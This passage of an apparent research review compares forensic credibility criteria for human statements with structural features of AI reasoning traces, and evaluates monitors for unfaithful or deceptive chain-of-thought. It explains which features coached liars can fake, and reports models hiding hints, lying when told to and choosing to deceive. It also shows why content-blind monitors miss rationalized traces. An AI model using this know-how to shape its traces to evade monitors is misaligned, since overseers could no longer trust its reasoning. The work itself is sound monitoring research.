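If the 45 people in the 2000 experiment formed equal groups of 15, the 95% confidence interval for its effect is roughly:

0.11 ± 1.96 × √(2/15) = −0.61 to 0.83

So coached liars might score well above truth tellers, or truth tellers might keep a lead larger than the 0.55 average across studies of adults. Amado and colleagues call the evidence on coached liars inconclusive and consider the studies too few and too different to pool.

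The 2004 experiment is larger but has a similar problem. Among people given the full advice, the gap between truth tellers and liars had an effect size of about 0.2, with a confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.6. The gap was significant without the full advice and not significant with it, but the change in the gap was not significant, so it is uncertain whether the advice removes the whole gap.

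The evidence that coaching raises scores is better. Informed liars scored significantly higher than uninformed liars in the 2000 study, and the full advice significantly raised scores in the 2004 study. Low power can't explain these results because it makes real effects easier to miss, although small studies tend to exaggerate the effects they find.

In the 2004 experiment, other raters also scored the same interviews for reality monitoring, which the advice had not been designed to address. Truth tellers outscored liars by about 1.5 standard deviations with only an instruction to give detail, and by about 0.7 with the full advice. Coaching on one list of criteria thus roughly halved the gap on another, probably because the lists overlap. Keeping a criterion secret may therefore protect it only partly if the liar learns about related ones.

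### Rehearsing the story

A coach can also work on the story without teaching the criteria. *Detecting Children's Lies* (Warren, Dodd and colleagues, 2012) collected interviews with eight children who had needed emergency treatment, mostly for a broken bone or a cut that required stitches. Another 24 children, matched by age and sex, invented similar injuries. Eight had only a moment to think, eight had a day to prepare alone, and eight practiced with their parents twice a day for four days.

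The researchers gave the parents a short list of things to include, such as where and when the injury happened, who was there and how people reacted. They did not teach the parents CBCA. Each of 514 university students then read one transcript and judged whether the child was telling the truth.

| Type of account | Share of judgments that it was true |
|---|---|
| True | 48% |
| Invented on the spot | 50% |
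| Invented with a day to prepare | 50% |
| Invented and rehearsed with parents | 74% |

The students believed the rehearsed lies far more often than the truth. But the honest children had no coaching, so the experiment can't show whether rehearsal helps liars in particular or makes any child more convincing. Honest witnesses often prepare for court too. The 514 judgments also covered only eight children in each group, and the students had no training in CBCA.

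The four groups of transcripts did not differ significantly in length or in any of seven kinds of detail, including people, places, times and emotions. With eight transcripts per group, the study could have missed a difference in length of less than about 200 words between two groups, and the average transcript had only 297 words. Still, there is no sign that the students believed the rehearsed stories because they were longer. Warren and colleagues suggest that parents helped the children remove inconsistencies. The transcripts might also have differed in structure, since the researchers did not measure order or corrections.

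An older experiment found that trained assessors can also have trouble with prepared stories. Hänert reports that Joffe and Yuille (1992) compared true and false accounts from 142 children aged eight and ten, and varied how fully they instructed the children who gave false accounts. The CBCA criteria distinguished true accounts from partly instructed lies only among the older children, and did not distinguish true accounts from fully instructed lies at either age.

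### Cheap and costly features

Coaching should affect some criteria more than others. Liars who know about a feature can add it easily and safely unless faking it requires something they lack, such as a memory of the event, or makes the lie easier to expose.

Several of the content criteria seem easy for liars to meet. Rutta (2001) found that training raised the number of details about time, place, conversation and inner states. Wrege (2004) found that people could not produce unusual details, complications or misunderstood details on request. *The Strategic Meaning of CBCA Criteria From the Perspective of Deceivers* (Maier, Niehaus and colleagues, 2018) reports a consistent result from Hommers, who selected children whose invented accounts had scored higher in total than their true ones. Complications, misunderstood details and references to related events outside the story still distinguished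 the true accounts from the invented ones.

A coach can give a liar a complication that the liar couldn't invent alone. Vrij's participants did not have to think of one, because the experimenter suggested dropping the discs. Help can therefore make a feature that is hard to produce easy for a liar, at least until the interviewer asks about it.

Liars also leave out some features by choice, so their beliefs about what looks honest matter. Maier and colleagues asked 135 people to imagine they would lose their job unless they gave their boss a convincing false excuse for being late. Participants rated how including each of a list of features would affect their credibility, from −2 (harm) to +2 (help). Describing emotions averaged 0.71, spontaneous corrections −0.92, and unusual details −0.97.

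Maier and colleagues also summarize two earlier studies that cover order and the amount of detail, which those averages leave out. In one, 120 women imagined making a false rape accusation on behalf of a friend who had really been raped. In the other, 50 people imagined falsely accusing a neighbor of trapping them in a cellar. Both groups thought the lie would be more convincing if it was logical and had plenty of detail, and less convincing if it told events out of order.

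| Structural criterion | What people think it does for a lie | Was it in the 2004 advice? | What a liar would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical structure | Helps | No | Make the parts of the story fit together |
| Unstructured production | Harms | No | Move parts of the story out of order without losing the thread |
| Quantity of details | Helps | Yes | Invent more, and remember it |
| Spontaneous corrections | Harms | Yes | Plan a mistake and correct it |

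These answers are about imaginary situations, and people may behave differently when they actually have to lie. Opinions can also change with the situation, since self-criticism seemed helpful to people inventing an excuse for their boss but harmful to the women imagining a rape accusation.

Spontaneous corrections are probably the easiest of the four for a liar to fake, since one sentence of advice could remove the liar's reason for avoiding them. In the tram story, the liar could put the theft at the second stop and then say, "No, it was the third." But the 2004 results are only for total scores, so they don't show how many more corrections the coached liars made.

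Telling events out of order also looks easy, though none of these experiments taught it. A liar could invent the theft in chronological order, then start the account with the missing phone and go back to the crowded tram. People can even produce disorder without trying. Hänert describes an experiment in which Köhnken and Wegener (1982) showed a film of a family argument to some teenage girls and gave others only a short description of it. The girls who had not seen the film gave the more disjointed accounts. Keeping the invented events straight under an interviewer's questions would be the difficult part, and a scorer who looks only at the order would not test that.

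Even if coaching had changed the order of the accounts in 2004, the scores might not have shown it. The two raters' scores for unstructured production correlated at only 0.20, which was not significantly different from zero. Their agreement was better but still poor on logical structure (0.34) and corrections (0.35). They agreed well only on quantity of details (0.76).

Logical structure and quantity of details are harder to classify. Liars already try to provide both, so telling them to do so may add little. If they still fall short, it is more likely because they lack the ability. The invented birth stories in Wolf and Steller's study were short, which suggests that people can find it hard to make up a long account. But the children in Warren's study described invented injuries at about the same length as real ones, so the difficulty seems to depend on how much there is to tell.

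Liars may find it easier to make an account logical than to make it detailed. A script already provides a sensible sequence, and rehearsal lets them fix contradictions. In a study by Landry and Brigham (1992), which Hänert also summarizes, logical structure was significantly more common in invented accounts of traumatic experiences than in true ones.

### Telling everyone the criterion

The best way to counter coaching is to pick a criterion that liars can't safely meet, and then announce it. The verifiability approach, developed by Galit Nahari, Vrij and Ronald Fisher, is based on this idea. Interviewers look for details they could check, such as a card payment, a phone call or the name of someone who was present. Liars want to give plenty of detail but have reason to avoid details that could expose them.

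In a mock-crime experiment, Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2014) told half the participants that the researchers would look at whether the details they gave could be checked. The informed truth tellers gave more checkable details as a result, but the informed liars did not. Informing people therefore made lies easier to detect, whereas informing them about CBCA had tended to make lies harder to detect.

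A simple calculation shows why. Let B be what a speaker gains from the extra credibility a detail brings, and e the effort of providing it. A liar also faces a chance p that a check will expose the lie, with a loss L if it does. The detail is worth including for truth tellers but not for liars when:

e < B < e + p × L

Suppose B is 10, e is 1, L is 40 and there is a 50% chance of exposure. A truth teller gives up 1 to gain 10, while a liar has an expected loss of 1 + 0.5 × 40, or 21. Announcing the criterion encourages the truth teller to mention the card payment and gives the liar no reason to invent one.

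The advantage disappears if nobody is likely to check, because p is then close to zero. A liar can also borrow checkable details from something that happened. A burglar who had coffee near the house an hour before the crime can produce a genuine receipt, which makes his story look better but doesn't show where he was during the crime. An honest person who spent the evening alone at home may have almost no checkable details to offer.

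Purely structural features lack this protection. An investigator can ask a café whether a customer paid by card at ten past three, but no outside record could show that a correction was fake or that a witness should have told the story in a different order. For these features p is zero, so the liar needs only the effort e, which may be no greater than the truth teller's. If an assessor announced that corrections count as a sign of honesty, liars and truth tellers would have the same reason to add them.

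Length comes closest to being an exception, because each new claim gives an investigator more to check and the liar more to remember. But that risk arises only if someone reads the claims. If the assessor only counts words, a liar can truthfully describe the weather, the route to the tram stop and breakfast, and add nothing that could expose the theft as an invention. Producing the extra words can still take a person considerable effort, but it takes a language model very little.

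## What the visible structure of a reasoning trace predicts

Most research on the shape of reasoning traces tries to predict wrong answers. These are easy to label with an answer key, whereas unfaithful or deceptive traces are hard to label. But a wrong answer is not a sign of unfaithfulness or deception. The model that worked out 17 × 6 as 112 reasoned faithfully and made a mistake. If a model copies a correct hint without mentioning it, its trace is unfaithful even though its answer is right.

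### Measuring a short trace

Suppose a model has to find two whole numbers that add up to 17 and multiply to 72, as in the earlier example, and writes:

1. I need two whole numbers that add up to 17 and multiply to 72.
2. Try 6 and 12, which multiply to 72.
3. They add up to 18, which is too high.
4. Wait, try 4 and 18, which multiply to 72.
5. They add up to 22, which is too high.
6. Alternatively, try 8 and 9, which multiply to 72.
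7. They add up to 17, which is right.
8. So the numbers are 8 and 9.

In another run, the same model writes only steps 1, 6, 7 and 8, without the word "alternatively".

A program first has to split the trace into steps. It can cut at line breaks, which gives eight steps here, or at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which gives three. Step counts from studies that split traces differently are therefore not comparable.

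Counting is then enough to measure length, repetition and switches of approach. The longer trace has 73 words. Its steps contain 49 four-word phrases, and six of them, such as "which multiply to 72", repeat an earlier one. A search for words that signal a switch of approach finds two.

Failed branches are harder to measure. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, define the failed-step fraction as:

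failed-step fraction = steps in abandoned attempts / all steps

Steps 2 to 5 belong to attempts the model abandoned, so the fraction is 4/8, or 0.5. These steps count as failed even though everything in them is true.

The last measures need a graph that links each step to the later steps that use it. In the simplest version, step 1 leads to three attempts: 2 then 3, 4 then 5, and 6 then 7 then 8. That makes seven links. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Minds of LLMs*, calculate four numbers from such a graph:

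- Density is the number of links divided by steps × (steps − 1).
- The branching ratio is the share of steps that lead to more than one later step.
- The convergence ratio is the share of steps that draw on more than one earlier step.
- Linearity is the share of steps with no more than two links in total.

| Measure | Eight-step trace | Four-step trace | Does it require reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
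| Length | 73 words | 37 words | No |
| Repeated four-word phrases | 6 of 49 (12%) | 1 of 25 (4%) | No |
| Switch words | 2 | 0 | No |
| Failed-step fraction | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| Density | 7/56 = 0.125 | 3/12 = 0.25 | Yes |
| Branching ratio | 1/8 = 0.125 | 0 | Yes |
| Convergence ratio | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Linearity | 7/8 = 0.875 | 1 | Yes |

These numbers don't show why the second trace is short, because they would all be the same whether the model solved the problem immediately or got "8 and 9" from a hint.

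### Who draws the graph

The graph also depends on which links the person drawing it includes. In step 7, a sum of 17 is "right" only because 17 is the target set in step 1. If we link step 1 to all three checks of the sums, the longer trace has ten links instead of seven, and its convergence ratio rises from 0 to 0.375. A reader has to understand the steps to choose between the two graphs.

Researchers use language models to turn traces into graphs. Feng and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet draw each graph and color the failed attempts. Xiong and colleagues split traces at blank lines, then had a DeepSeek model merge the fragments into larger steps and judge whether each step supports, contradicts or is independent of each later one. Because the model's judgments varied, they repeated each question and kept only links on which the answers mostly agreed.

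Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, used one model to extract the claims from solutions to logic puzzles and a smaller one to link them into graphs. The researchers checked 200 of the inferences by hand and found 75.5% fully correct, under a strict standard that counted one missing premise as an error. A monitor built on such graphs would still be working from these mistakes. It would also have to read the trace's content, so it would lose most of the cost and privacy advantages of a content-blind monitor.

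Simple counts are a poor substitute for reading the trace. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared them with a system in which a language model interprets each step and a program tracks what the trace has established so far. In one logic puzzle, the reasoning model repeated a deduction from 20 steps earlier, but in completely new words, so a search for repeated phrases missed it. The same search would wrongly flag the short trace above, which repeats phrases while doing new arithmetic each time.

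Switch words, which the researchers used to look for places where a model gave up on an approach that could still have worked, did no better. In about half of the steps they flagged, the model was right to switch because its approach could no longer succeed. Expert annotators confirmed 27% of the flagged steps as real failures. They confirmed only 32% of the steps that ARBOR flagged for the same failure, so reading the trace didn't solve this problem either. ARBOR's advantage was larger for repetition, where annotators confirmed 64% of its flags, compared with 49% of those based on repeated phrases.

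### Messy traces and wrong answers

Feng and colleagues provide the most careful evidence on wrong answers. They had ten reasoning models answer competition math problems and graduate-level science questions, 16 times each. Difficult questions produce both long traces and wrong answers, so length could seem to predict errors when it only reflects difficulty. To avoid this, they subtracted each question's average from the scores of its 16 traces and compared what was left. Statement Validity Assessment calls for this kind of baseline.

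For the same question, shorter traces were more often correct in most models. Traces that spent less of their length rechecking earlier work were also more often correct in most models, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern in math. The most consistent measure was the fraction of failed steps, and traces with a lower fraction were more often correct in all ten models, on both math and science.

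The researchers then generated 64 traces for each problem and picked the one with the lowest failed-step fraction. On 30 problems from a 2025 math competition, this improved accuracy by roughly 5–13% over picking at random. In another test, they took traces that had ended in wrong answers, deleted a failed branch, and let the model continue from there. Deleting the last failed branch raised the share of correct answers from 10% to 24% for DeepSeek R1 and from 17% to 27% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Feng and colleagues conclude that failed attempts bias the reasoning that comes after them. But all of these traces had gone wrong somewhere, so removing any late part would give the model another chance to avoid the mistake, which could explain part of the improvement.

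Xiong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.67 between branching and accuracy across averages, not single traces, so their result conflicts with this less than it seems to. They tested three models with three styles of prompt, and correlating the nine resulting averages gives the same figure. The largest model answered 56.2% of questions correctly with a branching ratio of 0.84 when its prompt had no worked examples, and 50.1% with a ratio of 0.28 when it had long ones. Better models and freer prompts can therefore produce both more branching and more correct answers, even if the trace with more dead ends is usually the wrong one for any given question. The measures also differ, since a step that leads to two successful steps counts as branching but not as failure.

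Berdoz and colleagues had a different label. Their models solved grid puzzles, so a program could check each claim in a trace against the puzzle. Larger graphs contained a smaller share of correct claims (a correlation of −0.67), and so did longer traces (−0.58), mainly because harder puzzles need more work. To separate structure from difficulty, they proposed a measure of efficiency. It starts with one unit of "flow" at the claims that depend on nothing earlier and divides it equally wherever a claim leads to several others. Then:

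efficiency = (log V − H) / (log V − log C)

V is the number of claims, C is the number needed to state the solution, and H is the entropy of the flow, which is highest when every claim carries the same amount of flow. Efficiency was almost uncorrelated with length (−0.05) and modestly correlated with the share of correct claims (0.33). On one type of puzzle, failed traces were less than half as efficient as successful ones.

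The measure can give odd results on other tasks. If we treat the steps of the number problem as claims, and the answer as one claim, the eight-step trace has an efficiency of 0.05. The four-step trace scores 0, because the flow runs evenly along a single line. So the trace with two dead ends scores as slightly more efficient than the one with none. This is less of a problem for grid puzzles, because their solutions contain many claims, but a monitor would have to work on whatever task an agent is doing.

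When a model backtracks may matter as well as how much. *The Shape of Overthinking* examined 6,000 traces of a small Qwen model working on competition math. Early, isolated corrections were often compatible with a right answer. Traces that ended in wrong answers more often had serious backtracking that continued and clustered late. This fits the number problem, where the model makes two quick corrections and then finishes.

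The length of a trace can predict wrong answers surprisingly well. In the study by Li and colleagues, a formula that used only the type of puzzle and the length of the trace scored wrong answers higher than right ones 86% of the time. This figure is the AUC, the same measure used earlier for human statements, where it was the chance that a true account outscores a false one. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing.

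These results mostly show that a messy trace often means the model is struggling, so they can't be applied directly to detecting unfaithful reasoning. A model that rationalizes an answer it already has may not be struggling. Feng and colleagues note that a trace can reach a wrong answer even when every step in its graph counts as successful. A monitor that flags traces with many failed steps would catch honest struggles and might miss the tidiest rationalizations, but flagging those with few failed steps would include every easy question.

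### Comparing several traces

A single trace gives little to compare with, so some researchers generate many for the same question. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, did this with TRACT, a program that looks for signs of wrong answers in ten traces at once. It uses 11 features, all of which a program can compute without a language model:

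| Group | What the program measures |
|---|---|
| Coherence | Question marks per step; words per step; share of steps no longer than the one before |
| Structure | Whether hedging words such as "maybe" become more common; use of colons; length of the longest step; number of steps in the longest trace; whether step lengths become more irregular |
| Content | Differences in vocabulary between traces at the midpoint and at the end; capitalized words repeated from one step to the next |

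The last group is called "content", but it hardly involves meaning. Suppose one trace ends with "So the numbers are 8 and 9" and another with "So the numbers are 6 and 12". These endings contain nine distinct words and share five of them, so the program scores their difference as 1 − 5/9, or 0.44. Replacing "numbers" with a nonsense word in both traces would not change the score. By the earlier test for separating shape from content, this difference is a structural feature of a set of traces.

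Zollicoffer and colleagues worried that existing detectors might rely only on the final answer, so they designed two checks that leave the reasoning unchanged. FORCE replaces every final answer with the correct one, and REMOVE deletes the lines that state the answer. A flawed derivation is still flawed after either change, so a detector that uses the reasoning should still work.

Several detectors did badly. RACE, tested on science questions answered by Google's Gemma model, had an AUC of 59% under REMOVE but only 24% under FORCE, far below the 50% expected from guessing. TRACT usually scored almost the same under both. This is to be expected, because TRACT deletes the lines that announce the answer before measuring the trace, so the two checks hardly change its input. Its scores still show that the rest of the trace contains useful information.

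How much a trace's structure predicts depends on the model. With the correct answer filled in, TRACT had an AUC of 84% for Nvidia's Nemotron on puzzles about tracking swapped objects. On the same kind of puzzle, its AUC for Amazon's Nova Pro was 45%, slightly worse than guessing, so testing a monitor only on Nemotron would have given a misleading picture of how well it works on other models.

The structural group was most useful on a test of causal reasoning, where it alone had an AUC of 66%. All three groups together averaged about 65%, so the other features added nothing. An AUC of 66% corresponds to an effect size of about 0.6, close to the 0.51 for summed scores in human statements. In math, the content group alone reached 80%, and all three groups together averaged about 79%. On science questions, the content group alone reached 67.5% and all three together about 71%, which suggests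 that structure and coherence added a few points.

TRACT also combines all ten traces into one score for the question, so it can't identify which of the ten went wrong. Unlike Feng and colleagues' analysis, it doesn't remove the effect of difficulty, so a high score may mean only that the question is hard for this model. The score can help someone decide whether to trust an answer, but it is weak evidence that the model is hiding something.

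Larger collections of traces can show more about how a model usually behaves. Researchers have generated 1,000 traces for one prompt and grouped sentences that express the same idea, such as "1 + 2 = 3" and "2 + 1 = 3", so that each trace becomes a path through a shared map. Given the beginning of a new trace, the map could help predict how often the model would go on to answer correctly, about as well as a strong language model that had read the beginning and 20 sample traces. The prediction was again about correctness, and the grouping required language models. An operator could use such a map to see when a trace takes a path that the model rarely takes on that prompt, but someone would still have to find out why.

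### When a model hides a hint

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known comparison of trace length and unfaithfulness. Chen and colleagues gave reasoning models hints and checked whether the traces mentioned them. Under 20% of the traces disclosed reliance on a hint, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (Morales, Dominik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the unfaithful traces were also longer than the faithful ones.

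The greater length of unfaithful traces is the opposite of the usual pattern in people, whose invented accounts tend to be shorter. It is also surprising because a longer trace gives a model more opportunities to mention the hint. Perhaps models write more when they have to build an argument for an answer they would not have reached alone. Or harder questions may lead models both to write longer traces and to use hints without mentioning them more often, in which case the difference has more to do with the questions than with unfaithfulness. Comparing traces on the same question, as Feng and colleagues did for wrong answers, would help distinguish these explanations.

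Length is probably not a reliable sign of unfaithfulness, since the two were almost unrelated in the earlier test with reversed questions.

An unreported hint might leave the shape of a trace almost unchanged. A model makes many small choices as it writes, such as which fact to mention, how to phrase it, and whether to question the last step. A hint can slightly bias each choice toward one answer without producing any step that looks unusual.

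Suppose a model considers 21 arguments, each favoring answer A or answer B, and chooses the answer with more arguments on its side. Without a hint, each argument has a 50% chance of favoring A, so the model chooses A half the time. If a hint raises that chance to 60%, the model chooses A about 83% of the time. The trace has 21 arguments either way. On average, the hint moves about two of them from B to A, which a monitor that ignores content can't detect.

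Experiments with a small DeepSeek model are consistent with this. Researchers took traces that followed a wrong hint without mentioning it, cut them off at different points, and had the model continue without the hint. The more of the original trace they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, so the hint's influence had built up gradually. In informal tests, even stronger models that read the traces often accepted the flawed reasoning, though they could answer the questions by themselves.

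However, the traces written with hints did contain fewer expressions of doubt and fewer words such as "wait" and "alternatively". Accounts that people invent also contain slightly fewer corrections. A classifier using only word frequencies was 65–75% accurate at telling the hinted traces from ones written without hints, which is similar to the accuracy of the full lists of forensic criteria. But the classifier could use any word, including words about the subject, so we don't know how much of its success came from backtracking. A monitor would also have a different task, because it would have to separate traces that hide a hint from traces that admit to one.

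### When a model lies

Few studies seem to test the structure of a trace directly against labeled deception. Morales and colleagues come closest to doing this for trace length. They gave three models 210 multiple-choice questions and told them to play a truth-teller, a liar, or someone who answers without caring what is true. The models chose the right answer at least 99.9% of the time as truth-tellers and a wrong one at least 96% of the time as liars. The researchers then compared how much the models wrote before answering.

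| Model | Length when lying (truth-telling = 1) | Length when ignoring truth (truth-telling = 1) | Right answers when ignoring truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-e4b | 1.1 | 1.1 | 12% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.0 | 2.1 | 76% |
| Qwen-3.5-9b | 3.1 | 4.0 | 41% |

Gemma skipped the reasoning altogether in 28% of its runs as a truth-teller and 6% of its runs as a liar. The table leaves out those runs.

Morales and colleagues had predicted longer reasoning from liars because people take longer to respond when they lie. This comparison may explain why the direction differs from that of human statements. A witness's statement leaves out the thinking behind it, while a reasoning trace is closer to that thinking, so the trace's length may be more like the witness's response time than the length of their statement. An earlier project's finding fits this idea. Deceptive answers from GPT-3.5-turbo, which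 does not write separate reasoning, were shorter than truthful ones.

In the third role, where the model is meant not to care about the truth, traces were about as long as the liars', or longer. This doesn't fit the theory. The researchers expected the shortest traces here, because someone who doesn't care about the truth has no need to work it out and then avoid it. GPT-OSS still chose the right answer 76% of the time in this role and wrote twice as much as when it was told to be truthful, so the extra length can't be a sign of false answers alone. Some of it came from models reasoning about what the role required or whether the instruction was a test of their safety training. Liars' traces may also have been longer because they had three wrong options to choose from, while truth-tellers had only one right option.

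Anyone reading these traces would also have noticed the deception. In one, GPT-OSS writes that the correct answer is D and that a liar must therefore choose something else. The result could still matter to outsiders who can't see the trace. As of September 2026, OpenAI withheld the raw reasoning from its customers but reported its exact length. However, Morales and colleagues compared groups of traces, and have not yet shown how many individual lies a length cut-off would catch or how many honest answers it would flag.

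The relationship between trace length and deception may even reverse when nobody tells the model to lie. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) tested whether models would recommend deception to a user, and found that they became more honest the longer they reasoned. It judged honesty by the model's advice, and recommending deception is not quite the same as lying. Still, a monitor that flagged long traces based on the role-playing experiment could flag the more honest ones.

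In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) studied models that chose to deceive without being told to. They built five situations in which deception could help the model, including a card game with bluffing and the sale of a used car with hidden defects. They knew the hidden cards and defects, so a program could label each outcome as honest or deceptive. They ran each situation repeatedly until they had one honest and one deceptive trace from the same starting point, and collected 100,000 traces this way from four models. The labels are imperfect, since a guide who gives a bad direction in a maze counts as deceptive even if it was an honest mistake.

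To find where a model committed to deceiving, researchers cut its reasoning traces off after different sentences and had the model finish each truncated trace 50 times. They counted a sentence as a point of commitment if adding it raised the share of deceptive endings by more than 30 percentage points. Between 16% and 58% of the deceptive traces had one, depending on the model.

They then tested whether the words in a trace could identify these points. A classifier trained on four situations and tested on the fifth had an AUC of at most 54%, barely better than guessing. Words associated with bluffing at cards, for example, are not much use for detecting a dishonest car dealer. The test covered only words, so it doesn't rule out length, failed branches or links between steps as signs of deception.

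The position of the commitment is closer to a structural feature, but it doesn't look promising as a sign of deception. In one Llama model, deceptive traces reached their first commitment point 58% of the way through on average, while honest traces reached the equivalent turn towards honesty at 67%. The order was reversed in GPT-OSS-20B, with averages of 57% for deceptive traces and 53% for honest ones. In the two Qwen models, the averages were less than one percentage point apart. A monitor also couldn't read these positions from a single trace, because finding them takes hundreds of extra runs.

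The paired traces would suit a direct test of shape. Both traces in a pair start from the same situation, so difficulty could not explain a difference in length or in the number of dead ends. Signs of deception in the wording did not carry over to a new task, and training on four situations and testing on the fifth would show whether structural signs do.

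## What structure inside the model adds

A model could write the same steps whether it worked out the answer along the way or had it from the start, so some researchers look for structure in the model's internal computation.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token (a word or part of a word). Anyone with a copy of the model can record these states while the model writes a reasoning trace.

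### Paths through hidden states

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Topology of Reasoning*, turned hidden states into graphs without anyone reading the steps. They split each trace at line breaks, averaged the hidden states within each step, and grouped the steps from all the questions into 200 clusters by similarity. Each cluster became a node, so each trace became a path from node to node. In one DeepSeek model, one cluster contained multiplications, another additions, and a third contained steps that began with "Wait".

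They measured three properties of these paths:

- A cycle is a return to a node after a visit to a different one.
- The diameter is the longest of the shortest routes between connected nodes. Each link is as long as the distance between the centers of its two clusters.
- The small-world index is high when nodes form tight local groups but the routes between them stay short. It compares the clustering (C) and the average route length (L) with those of a random graph:

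S = (C / C of a random graph) / (L / L of a random graph)

Minegishi and colleagues compared an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-32B, with a version that DeepSeek trained to reason. The table shows the share of traces with at least one cycle, computed from hidden states 90% of the way through the layers.

| Problems | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 13% | 61% |
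| Competition math (MATH500) | 6% | 75% |
| Harder competition math (AIME 2024) | 33% | 93% |

The reasoning model's graphs also had larger diameters and, on the hardest problems, a higher average small-world index (0.24 compared with 0.04). However, both averages are far below 1, the usual threshold for calling a network small-world.

These measures seem to track how much a model explores and rechecks, which increases with reasoning training and with the difficulty of the problem. They probably also increase with the length of the trace. If a model moved at random among 200 nodes, never staying on the same one twice in a row, about 17% of ten-step traces would contain a cycle, and so would more than 99% of fifty-step traces. A reasoning model that simply wrote more would therefore have more cycles.

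Cycles also aren't always useful. A 14-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model had cycles in every trace on the hardest problems, but it was less accurate than the 32-billion-parameter version, which had them in 93% of traces. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that some of the smaller model's cycles came from switching between languages.

The traces were not labeled as faithful or unfaithful. A model that pretends to recheck its work could return to the "Wait" cluster as often as one that really rechecks it. The clusters largely follow the text the model is writing, so the graph is closer to another description of the trace than to independent evidence of how the model reached its answer.

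### Tracing influence through the model

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, looked more directly at the computation. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification, makes an attribution graph for each step of a trace. This graph maps how parts of the model influenced its prediction of the next token at the end of the step. The method works as follows:

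1. The researchers replace some of the model's components with transcoders, which imitate the originals using features that people can more easily interpret. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, and no more than 128 of them are active at once.
2. Starting from the predicted token, a program traces influence back through the active features to the input text.
3. It keeps the features and links that account for most of the influence (80%, for example), then measures the graph. The measurements include how many features are active, how strongly they are active, and how densely they are connected.
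4. A classifier uses these measurements to predict whether the step is correct.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The baselines in the table include measures of the model's confidence and simpler classifiers that use its hidden states.

| Task | Share of steps that were wrong | AUC of best baseline | AUC of circuit method | Correct steps flagged when catching 95% of wrong ones |
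|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 76% | 92% | 37% |
| True/false logic | 0.2% | 59% | 76% | 79% |
| Math word problems | 6.6% | 63% | 70% | 80% |

An AUC of 92% is impressive, but a detector with that score would still raise many false alarms because errors are rare. Out of 10,000 arithmetic steps, about 120 would be wrong. To catch 114 of them, the detector would also flag about 3,660 correct steps, so only 3% of its flags would be right.

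The method also transferred badly between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic had an AUC of only 57% on word problems, and one trained on word problems had 46% on true/false logic, which is worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks together brought the AUC back to 91% for arithmetic and 71% for word problems, but only to 65% for logic. A developer would therefore need labeled examples from the kinds of task the monitor will be used on.

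Measurements of how the graph's parts were connected mattered least. When Zhao and colleagues removed them from the arithmetic classifier, its AUC fell from 92.5% to 90.9%. Removing measurements of individual features' activity and influence lowered it to 88.3%. Much of the useful information was therefore about what particular parts of the model were doing, rather than the graph's overall shape.

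Individual features can also show why a step failed. When the model had to work out 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), it correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7. The researchers found an unusually active feature associated with multiplication and set it to zero. The model then did the addition first and reached the right answer, 147. This case study shows that the feature helped cause the mistake, but it doesn't establish a general repair method.

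Predicting errors is still different from detecting unfaithfulness. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, experts labeled over 1,000 traces as faithful or unfaithful. They judged 189 of the 393 traces with wrong answers faithful, and 185 of the 790 with right answers unfaithful. Zhao and colleagues also say their method takes too much computing power to be a practical monitor.

### Comparing the trace with the circuits

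*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses similar circuits to look for unfaithfulness itself. Its system, CIE-Scorer, represents each trace as two graphs, one for the sentences the model displayed and one for the computation behind them. It flags the trace if the graphs differ too much.

To limit computation, CIE-Scorer traces circuits only from selected tokens in each sentence. It gives priority to tokens where the model's prediction was uncertain and where a different choice would have changed the rest of the sentence or what the model predicted next. A neural network then compresses each sentence's circuit into a list of numbers.

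For the displayed sentences, the system averages hidden states from the model's 15th layer, so this graph also requires access to the model. Both graphs link each sentence to the next one and to later sentences with similar numerical representations. A similarity link doesn't mean that one step logically depends on another.

The Fused Gromov–Wasserstein distance measures how badly the two graphs fit together when a program matches their nodes as well as possible. Any matching has two costs. The content cost is high if the matched nodes have very different numbers. The structure cost is high if two sentences have a strong link in one graph but their matches have a weak link in the other. The program can also split a node among several matches, and it looks for the matching that minimizes:

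α × structure cost + (1 − α) × content cost

The weight α sets how much structure matters relative to content. Suppose a trace has three sentences, α is 0.5, and the best matching pairs each sentence with its own circuit. Two sentences fit perfectly, and the third is a squared distance of 0.3 from its circuit, so the average content cost is 0.3/3 = 0.1. Suppose also that the link strengths differ by 0.25 for two of the nine ordered pairs of sentences, counting each sentence with itself, and match for the other seven. The average structure cost is 2 × 0.25²/9, or about 0.014. The total distance is 0.5 × 0.014 + 0.5 × 0.1, or about 0.057. CIE-Scorer would flag the trace if this distance was above a threshold chosen on separate examples.

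Shen and colleagues tested the system on Llama 3.1 8B's traces from *FaithCoT-Bench*. It classified 69% of the logic traces and 77–78% of the traces on the other three subjects correctly, compared with 36–43% for random guessing. The next table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of unfaithful traces that a detector flags with the share of flagged traces that are unfaithful. Perplexity measures how unlikely the wording is according to a model. The judge is a language model that reads the whole trace.

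| Subject | Random guessing | Perplexity | Judge that reads the trace | CIE-Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 35.4 | 19.2 | 77.7 | 60.8 |
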